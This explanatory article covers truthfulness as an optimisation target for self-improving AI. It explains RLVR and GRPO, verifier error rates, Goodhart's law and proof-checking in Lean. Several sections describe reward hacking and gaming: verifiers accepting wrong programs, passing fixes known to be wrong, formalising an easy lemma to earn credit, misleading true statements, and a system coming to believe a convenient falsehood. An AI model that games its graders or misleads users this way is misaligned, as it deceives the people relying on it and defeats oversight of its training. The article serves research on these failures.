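# Truthfulness as an optimisation target for self-improving AI: definition, measurement and gaming

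## How a measure of truth becomes a training target

Truthfulness is the property of making few false statements. To use it as an optimisation target, developers score an AI system's answers for truth and adjust the system to raise its average score. This approach is appealing because computers can check some claims easily, for example by comparing a total with the correct one, running a program or confirming a proof. It is most appealing for systems that help improve themselves, because they need a score that can be produced without a person reading every answer.

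Training optimises a score rather than truth itself. The score comes from a grader, which can be a program, an answer key, a person or another model. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ground truth that developers want. Ground truth is the correct label of a claim, as fixed by a source outside the system in training.

### From a question to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it), so the same question can produce a different answer on each try. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by having the model make several attempts, scoring them with a grader, and updating the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

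For chatbots, the scores long came mostly from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. An accepted answer earned a reward of 10 and a rejected one earned nothing, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the answer key. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. When the developers added a reward model's scores to the verifier's, results on school mathematics got worse, which suggests that an automatic check,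 where one exists, can work better than a learned estimate of quality.

For example, suppose a model is asked for a program that returns the median of any list of numbers. Any program it gives in reply amounts to a claim that the program does this for every list. The model writes eight programs, and the verifier runs each on a handful of test lists. Three pass and earn a reward of 1, while five fail and earn 0, so the group's mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

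Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into an update by comparing each answer with its siblings. In the simplest version, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean:

- each accepted program gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625;
- each rejected program gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375.

The update then pushes the log-probability of each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage. The positive and negative advantages balance, since three times 0.625 equals five times 0.375. An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, usually trains another large network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computation, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). That project used GRPO, and its graders included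 an answer matcher and a code executor.

The original GRPO formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.484, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. A recent recipe, *Rufus-Air* (2026), also drops it when training a search agent, because the division erases the size of the difference between scores, which matters when graders are noisy. In a group of sixteen, a lone success that beats the rest by 0.1 would get the same advantage, +3.75, as one that beats them by a full point.

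With or without the division, a group in which all the answers get the same verdict produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's chance of passing and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this is about 2% at p = 0.375 and about 66% at p = 0.05. Across the 215,608 problems of a large mathematics collection, the paper puts the share of such groups at 44% when each group has eight attempts. A model therefore learns nothing from a question if it never produces the true answer, or if every attempt passes, even when the verifier is wrong about some of them.

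### The verdict and the truth

Suppose every test list in the median example has an odd number of entries. One of the three passing programs sorts the list and returns a single middle entry. That is wrong for a list of four numbers, whose median is the average of the middle two, but no test covers even-length lists. The program is an accepted error, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. It receives +0.625, the same as the two correct programs, and the update makes all three more likely. A correct program that failed for an irrelevant reason, such as an output format the verifier could not parse, would receive −0.375, the same as the programs that failed because they were wrong.

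Nothing later in the calculation can undo this, because the verdict is the only information about correctness that enters it. Bay and Yearick write that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself". GRPO with a single end-of-answer reward also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says of DeepSeek's training that tangents and dead ends on the way to a right answer earn the same reward as the steps that led there. He objects to inferring from such training that the model has learned a sound process.

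Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the gap with two numbers: p, the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, as they assume, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Training raises p regardless of what happens to q. If we treat the fractions in the median example as the model's actual probabilities, p is 0.375 and q is one third, so a quarter of all answers are correct. If training then raises p to 0.6 and q rises to two thirds, the average reward increases by 60%, but only a fifth of answers are correct.

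A developer watching the reward curve would see only progress. Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. No monitor that relies on the record alone can therefore tell the two situations apart. The result is strict because it allows for any pattern of errors consistent with the verdicts. It does not apply when a monitor can also use outside knowledge, such as a person's observation that no test list has an even length.

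Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, long predates language models. It holds that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. For example, passing a set of tests may be good evidence that a program is correct, as long as nobody is selecting programs for passing those tests.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if a system has two available policies (ways of behaving) that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house where three rooms matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks cleaning the other two rooms higher.

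The median model before and after training is such a pair, since the later model scores higher with the verifier but lower on correctness. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises while the wanted quantity stays the same or falls. Hackability is a weaker condition, because a training run may never reach the bad policy, but it is hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues show that when any policy is allowed, including randomised ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. A useful unhackable pair of reward functions therefore requires a restricted set of policies.

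### Three forms of self-improvement

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a system produces outputs or changes to itself, scores them and keeps what scores well. The training just described is such a loop, because each updated model writes the answers used for the next update. In the simplest version of the loop, which *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample answers from a model, discard those that fail the check, and train the model to imitate the rest. *DeepSeekMath* reports that sampling new answers from the current model worked clearly better than reusing the starting model's answers, but only later in training, once the two models differed more.

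The same work found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many attempts but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. For that small 2024 model, training mostly increased the likelihood of correct answers it could already produce.

A system can also set its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both to propose tasks and to solve them. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to obtain the output. The model then has to predict that output from the program and the input. The other two types of task hide the input or the program instead. The solver earns a reward for a correct prediction. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved in three attempts out of eight would therefore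 earn the proposer 0.625. Without any human-written problems, this training raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one seven-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code.

The phrase "grading its own problems" could mislead, because the examiner only chooses the questions. The answers come from the executor, which is not part of the model. The method therefore works without a human answer key, but its problems are all about what programs do. An executor cannot determine what caused a war or whether a drug is safe.

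The most literal form of self-improvement is a system that rewrites its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design with an unusually strict rule for accepting such changes. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary tasks and a second program that generates candidate rewrites and searches for proofs about them. The proofs rely on axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and the utility it is meant to maximise. The machine carries out a rewrite only after finding a proof that switching now yields higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

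Under this rule, the machine must skip every change it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some improvements cannot be proved from its axioms, and many more would take an unrealistic amount of time and memory to prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, and their coding agent uses benchmark scores to evaluate its rewrites instead.

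That substitution makes the result depend on a grader again. A proof from true axioms covers every case within its scope, whereas a test score is evidence about the tested cases, as marked by the grader. Even a proof would not by itself make truth the target, because it guarantees improvement as measured by the utility function written into the axioms. If that function counted accepted answers, a rewrite that produced more accepted errors could be provably beneficial.

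These questions have become practical because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reported that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, although OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

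The evidence that AI can make discoveries is weaker than the evidence that it can write code and complete short tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. If a self-improvement loop builds the next model on an agent's report that its new method works, it needs a grader that can tell whether the report is true.

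## Deciding what counts as a true statement

Before a grader can tell whether a research agent's report is true, someone has to decide what the report claims and what would show those claims to be right or wrong. An operational definition of truthfulness is a set of such decisions, precise enough that two graders who follow it will usually reach the same verdict. Theoretical work can do without one. Adam Kalai and colleagues, for example, assume a set of errors in their 2025 analysis of why language models make things up. But a developer who wants a score to train on has to specify which statements count as errors.

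Take the statement "Paris has two million inhabitants". Before it can earn a score, the definition must settle:

- which statements are in scope, since a developer may want to grade plain assertions but not jokes, fiction or expressions of taste;
- what the statement means, because the city proper has about 2.1 million residents and the urban area more than ten million, and because "two million" needs a tolerance for rounding;
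- what evidence decides the matter, such as the French census;
- who or what does the grading;
- how errors and abstentions score, including whether "I don't know" beats a wrong answer and whether a wild error costs more than a near miss;
- the date, since both the population and the evidence about it change.

A model that gives a city's population as "two million" is right if the question concerns the city proper and badly wrong if it concerns the urban area. Training would make the same answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

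### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) set out an early, detailed standard of this kind, focused mainly on lies. People usually understand a lie as a false statement that the speaker does not believe, but it is unclear whether language models have beliefs or how anyone would identify them. The paper therefore defines an AI lie as a false statement that some process strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A sales chatbot trained to maximise purchases could lie in this sense even if its developer never meant to deceive anyone.

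Evans and colleagues propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The standard does not consider the system's reasons for making a statement or the statement's consequences. A ban on lies would require an evaluator to reconstruct why the system produced each statement. A ban on harmful falsehoods would also be hard to apply, because an evaluator would have to trace the consequences of a statement, and it would miss people who never discovered that a system had misled them.

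Evaluators first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything now known, including facts that emerged later. They then ask whether an AI system should have recognised the problem at the time. One way to test this is to put other systems in the same position. In the paper's example, a system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type, UVB. If nearly all other sales systems would describe the hat more accurately, or say that they don't know, the claim was negligent. Evaluators ignore how capable the original system is, since companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak ones. Because the comparison is with other systems, the standard also gets stricter as AI improves.

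For finer distinctions, evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. An ambiguous statement would get the average score of its interpretations, weighted by how likely listeners are to understand it each way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. If 90% of listeners would think of height and the rest of volume, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

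Averaging these scores over many statements would let a large number of half-truths outweigh a blatant lie. The paper suggests measuring the severity of each falsehood as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a higher *a* gives more weight to the worst cases. It takes two statements of accuracy 0.5 to equal one complete falsehood when *a* = 1, and eight when *a* = 3. A system graded on falsehoods per claim can also improve its score by adding obvious truths. If two of its ten claims are false, adding thirty trivial truths lowers the rate from 20% to 5%.

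Evans and colleagues would penalise confident answers to questions that divide informed people, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, but would allow suitably hedged ones. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

The paper describes certification bodies that would test systems before release and adjudication bodies that would rule on complaints afterwards. Either could rely on experts, on a decentralised crowd like Wikipedia's editors, or on people working with AI. Cheap software could screen most statements by predicting how a thorough investigation would turn out, leaving money for a few real investigations by expert panels or juries. These methods all require evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. The paper, written in 2021, assumes that a group of human experts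 would outperform AI on almost any question, which is no longer a safe assumption.

### Credibility, misleading truths and official error

Critics of the proposal objected that an institution can measure only whether statements pass its checks, which is better described as credibility than truthfulness. Passing the checks is a proxy for truth, and training can exploit the false statements that pass.

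A second difficulty is that true statements can mislead. Suppose a buyer wrongly believes that a used car has had only one owner. If a sales system truthfully says that the last owner had the car serviced every year, the buyer will conclude that it has been serviced all its life. If a standard rules out crude falsehoods but allows misleading truths, a system with an incentive to mislead may use them more, while people trust it more because it is certified.

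Evans and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the earlier statement misleading. A false answer would itself be a negligent falsehood. Critics replied that this protects only people who think to ask, and that a system that knows its user well could make misleading statements only when the user was unlikely to question them. They also doubted that hedging is always harmless, because when a normally well-informed system claims not to know something on which experts agree, listeners may doubt the experts.

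Penalties based on falsity can also fail to match harm. Suppose that a small error and a large error do equal harm, because people notice the large one more easily, and that halving the chance of one doubles the chance of the other. If both chances start at *k*, the total expected harm is proportional to 2*k*, the lowest possible. If the large error carries four times the penalty of the small one, the developer minimises the expected penalty by halving the chance of the large error and doubling the chance of the small one. This reduces the expected penalty from 5*k* to 4*k* but raises expected harm from 2*k* to 2.5*k*, or by 25%.

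The broadest objection is that a truthfulness standard enforces whatever a society believes. For example, a sixteenth-century certification body would have approved a system that recommended leeches for fever. Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism makes mistakes and that political interests could capture one for censorship or propaganda. As safeguards, they propose targeting only egregious falsehoods, letting systems express unorthodox views with caveats, keeping many rulings provisional and giving precedent little weight. Defenders of truthfulness standards added that the standards could be voluntary, with users choosing among competing evaluators, and that most questions in science, engineering and daily life are not politically controversial.

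These replies are convincing for egregious errors about well-established facts, but less so for disputed social questions. As critics noted, decentralised institutions have a weaker record on such questions than in areas with fast feedback, such as software. Also, if a grader accepts every suitably hedged answer to a disputed question during training, GRPO cannot teach the model which answer is closer to the truth.

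### Honesty and truth-seeking

Truthfulness concerns the relation between statements and the world. Honesty concerns the relation between statements and beliefs. Evans and colleagues add a third property, being "undeluded", for the relation between beliefs and the world. In their idealised form, for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S;
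- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is truthful. A system that believes nothing and says nothing is all three, so any training target also needs to reward answering.

Honesty has a loophole as a training target, although it may seem a fairer demand than truthfulness because nobody can avoid every mistake. If training rewards a system both for stating a convenient falsehood and for believing what it states, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. It can also be unclear whose beliefs matter. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, and an AI system built from many interacting parts could do the same.

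MASK, a benchmark that researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, scores honesty and accuracy separately. The model first answers neutral questions, and if its answers are consistent, they count as its belief. It then answers under pressure to say something else, for instance while playing a press officer with a scandal to deny. The model is scored as honest if its statement under pressure does not contradict its belief, and as accurate if its belief matches the known answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The test depends on the neutral answers being a good guide to belief, so a model that had learned to repeat the same falsehood in every setting would count as inaccurate but honest.

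Truth-seeking is about how a system arrives at its beliefs. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses the term to mean a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. The post imagines a chatbot in 1543 that was trained largely on church texts. A user asks it about Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. A dishonest chatbot thinks the theory is probably right but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman. An honest chatbot that does not seek the truth denies the theory because it contradicts the Pope. A truth-seeking chatbot reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and answers that the theory may be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

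The first two chatbots give the same reply, so a grader that sees only replies cannot tell them apart. If the grader's answer key also came from church texts, the grader would mark both as correct and penalise the third.

The post breaks the absence of truth-seeking into seven failures, including hiding conceptual confusion, repeating common wisdom and confirmation bias. It reports promising measures for six of them. Confirmation bias can be measured without an answer key, because if reasoning is ideal, nobody can predict from the starting belief alone which way that belief will change. If a model that starts out 70% confident regularly ends up more confident after thinking, whatever the question, its reasoning is biased towards what it already believed.

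However, progress on one measure rarely carried over to the others. In about half of the tests, training on one aspect either failed to improve another or made it worse. These results are preliminary, but they count against treating truth-seeking as a single quantity that a developer could turn into one reward.

### What theories of truth ask of a grader

Philosophers call a statement truth-apt if it can be true or false, and some statements may not be. *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, identifies two considerations that affect whether people treat a statement as truth-apt. One is objectivity, since people are less inclined to look for a truth about which food tastes best than about arithmetic. The other is knowability, since people may see little point in judging claims that no investigation could settle, such as those about the divine. People disagree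 about whether moral claims are truth-apt. A developer who asks raters to mark answers as true or false will therefore get some disagreements that have nothing to do with evidence, unless the definition specifies which subjects are in scope.

Philosophers have proposed competing accounts of what truth is. Oktar and colleagues treat three of them as hypotheses about how people judge truth, and each could also be the basis for a different grader design.

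On a correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the way the world is. A grader built on this theory needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a measurement, an official record or the result of running a program. Its grades are only as reliable as that evidence. A census can miscount, and a language model that grades from memory cannot check a statement directly against the world.

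According to a coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits with other statements or beliefs. A grader can check this from the text alone, so coherence is an attractive training signal where no answer key exists. But a well-constructed novel is also coherent without being true, and a grader that compares new claims with established beliefs would have rejected Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun.

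Under pragmatist theories, a statement is true if it stands up to scrutiny and reliably guides action. A pragmatist grader would act on the claim and see what happened, as an engineer does when building from a calculation. But useful beliefs can be inaccurate. Oktar and colleagues give the example of telling a tourist that certain mushrooms are deadly when they are only mildly poisonous. The warning produces the right action, so a grader that rewarded only outcomes would not correct it.

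Evans and colleagues avoid choosing between theories of truth by adopting a minimal condition, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This defines truth well enough for their purposes, but it does not specify what a grader should check a statement against.

People also take into account things that none of these theories includes. Oktar and colleagues describe research in which participants reached opposite verdicts on a statement depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was. Human raters could therefore factor in intent, which the negligent-falsehood standard leaves out. Asking raters how far a figure is from the official one would probably give cleaner data than asking whether the answer is true.

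### Tarski's theorem and self-grading

When a system grades itself, a well-known result in logic can seem to rule out success in advance. Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, from the 1930s, concerns formal languages such as that of arithmetic, whose sentences describe the natural numbers using addition, multiplication, equality and logical terms like "not" and "for every". Each sentence A can have a code number, written ⌜A⌝, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. According to the theorem, the language of arithmetic contains no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A of the language, the following holds in the natural numbers:

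True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

The proof resembles the liar paradox. If such a formula existed, a standard construction would produce a sentence L for which L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝) holds. In effect, L means "this sentence is not true". But the formula's defining property gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so L would be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible.

Tarski's theorem implies that no computer program used as a grader can correctly judge every sentence of arithmetic. An arithmetic formula can describe the behaviour of any program. If a program always stopped and accepted exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, the formula for "the program accepts sentence x" would be the definition of truth that Tarski ruled out. This limit applies equally to a separate grader and one inside the system, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

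Under Tarski's theorem, a program can still check 17 × 23 = 391 and every other arithmetic sentence that makes no claim about all numbers or about the existence of some number. For sentences that do make such claims, it can accept only those that come with a valid proof and leave the rest undecided. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but the definition doesn't give a program for deciding which sentences are true, and the richer language cannot define its own truth. When a model grades its own statements, the grading usually fails for reasons unrelated to the theorem. For example, a model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe will approve its own statement that the drug is safe.

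### The US government's "truth-seeking" rule

The United States government has written a definition of truthfulness into its rules for buying AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order, requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is lacking or contradictory. Although this principle is called "truth-seeking", it mostly concerns truthfulness and the expression of uncertainty, and does not require a model to challenge its own beliefs.

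The order gives a rough scope but no way to settle a disputed answer. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires them to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user resources and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for more, including scores on tests of honesty or accuracy, but the guidance names no test and sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups called the requirements "ill-defined".

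Agencies have nevertheless put the rule into practice. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) passed the guidance on to its contracting officers in May. In the autumn the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause with softer wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared and that contractors now had to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The clause also lets the government run automated assessments of truthfulness, and it gives contractors seven days to report any material change that makes a model's outputs substantially less truthful. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal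 rulemaking to follow.

A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates and a memo that called compliance with the White House directives mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order was thus still in force in late October 2026, although the 2025 guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The GSA clause makes the government a possible grader, but it remains open what evidence the government will use in its assessments and how it will treat a refusal to answer.

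### A worked example: "remote work lowers productivity"

An official, a manager or a research agent might want a model to get a claim like "remote work lowers productivity" right. This is a generic statement, like "birds lay eggs", which people accept even though male birds lay none. It does not specify how many workers or firms it covers. The table shows one way to turn it into a claim a grader could score.

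| Decision | Specification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claims about the average effect of working from home full time | Hybrid work; effects on hiring, staff turnover and wellbeing |
| Meaning | Among customer-support staff, three months at home reduces cases resolved per paid hour by at least 2%, compared with the office | Other occupations; quality of work; training of new staff; slower effects |
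| Evidence | The pooled result of randomised trials on a list that the graders fix in advance | Observational studies; firms that would never run a trial |
| Grader | Two analysts working separately, with a third to resolve disagreements | Any judgement about whether the trials resemble the reader's own workplace |
| Scoring | 1 for the right verdict, 0 for abstaining, −1 for the wrong verdict | The difference between a near miss and a serious error; the quality of the explanation |
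| Date | Trials published by 30 June 2026 | Later evidence; changes in software and management |

The analysts still need a rule for turning a statistical estimate into a verdict. They might call the claim true if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or below −2%, false if the whole interval lies above −2%, and unresolved otherwise. If the pooled trials show a 4% fall in productivity, with an interval from −7% to −1%, the verdict is "unresolved", because the fall could be smaller than 2%. If the specification had instead counted any fall in productivity, the same trials would make the claim true. The verdict here depends on the threshold, and evidence about remote work cannot determine whether that threshold should be 0% or 2%.

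The specification makes the answer checkable but leaves out most of the original question. A manager who asks about remote work probably wants to know whether to call a team of engineers back to the office, and a finding about support staff may be a poor guide. Keeping the everyday sentence would preserve the broader question, but a human or AI judge would then have to decide what the sentence means each time.

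Training on the narrow version could also discourage useful answers. Under this scoring rule, a model earns 1 point for reporting the 4% fall, explaining why the trials leave its size uncertain and warning that they provide little evidence about engineers. It would also earn 1 point for answering only "unresolved".

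## Proofs, tests and other answers a program can check

Human analysts had to assess the claim about remote work because no program could settle it. When a program can do the checking, the main tools are proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs; test suites, which run code on chosen inputs; and answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a known one. Passing any of these checks establishes something narrower than "this answer is true".

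### Proof assistants

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against Lean's logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the accompanying paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. In training, this error would do little harm, because a model cannot prove a false statement and would get no reward.

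A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built one into a formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The altered statement requires a difference of zero instead of an exact equality, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the experiment accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked.

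An expert can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements are very long once their definitions are included. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom announced a formal classification of the finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave the real one off the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable. A proof is weaker evidence for statements that an error could make trivial.

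The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and that it passed a slightly outdated version of an independent checker because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used that kernel in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel's creator reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). For a developer who uses several up-to-date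 kernels, a mismatched statement is more likely than a kernel bug to cause an error to be accepted.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the Lean proof establishes it whatever the written argument contains. But a grader that rewards the written argument because the Lean code compiles could reward a flawed explanation of a true result.

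### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI found a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended, and withdrew all three. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that contained such an error.

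About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, by Xena's count. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. They noted that 14 other papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Among 290 results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed to formalise every main theorem. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised more. The 38 results may well be correct, but their Lean code is not evidence for their main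 theorems. If training rewarded any paper whose Lean code compiled, a model could earn the reward by formalising an easy lemma.

Xena recommends asking four questions before trusting a Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel agrees. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, applied these questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean.

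### Test suites and answer matchers

A program that passes a test suite may still fail on inputs outside the suite, as the median program did on lists of even length. But a single failed test shows that the program is wrong, provided the test's expected output is right.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that test suites often accept wrong programs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. In 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests can cause the opposite error. Of the extra tests that language models wrote to close such gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected a correct fix.

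An answer matcher accepts a final answer if it agrees with the key under the matcher's rules. The answer is true only if the key is right, and the reasoning may still be wrong. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. For example, a matcher that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. One configuration also accepted any answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

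### Random and systematic errors

The effect of errors on training depends on their rate and on whether they are random or result from something in the answer that the model can learn to produce.

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability f⁻, and that nothing else about the answer affects these chances. A correct answer earns 1 − f⁻ on average and a wrong one earns f⁺. The difference between them is

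J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this difference drives learning. If f⁺ is 0.1 and f⁻ is 0.2, J is 0.7, and the training signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier but has the same direction. When J is 0, the verifier's verdict carries no information about correctness, and when J is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

Experiments mostly agree with this analysis. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct verdicts. It learned nothing when they reversed 50%. Tolerance for wrong verdicts varies between models, however. One from the Llama family collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30% of verdicts, although J was still 0.4.

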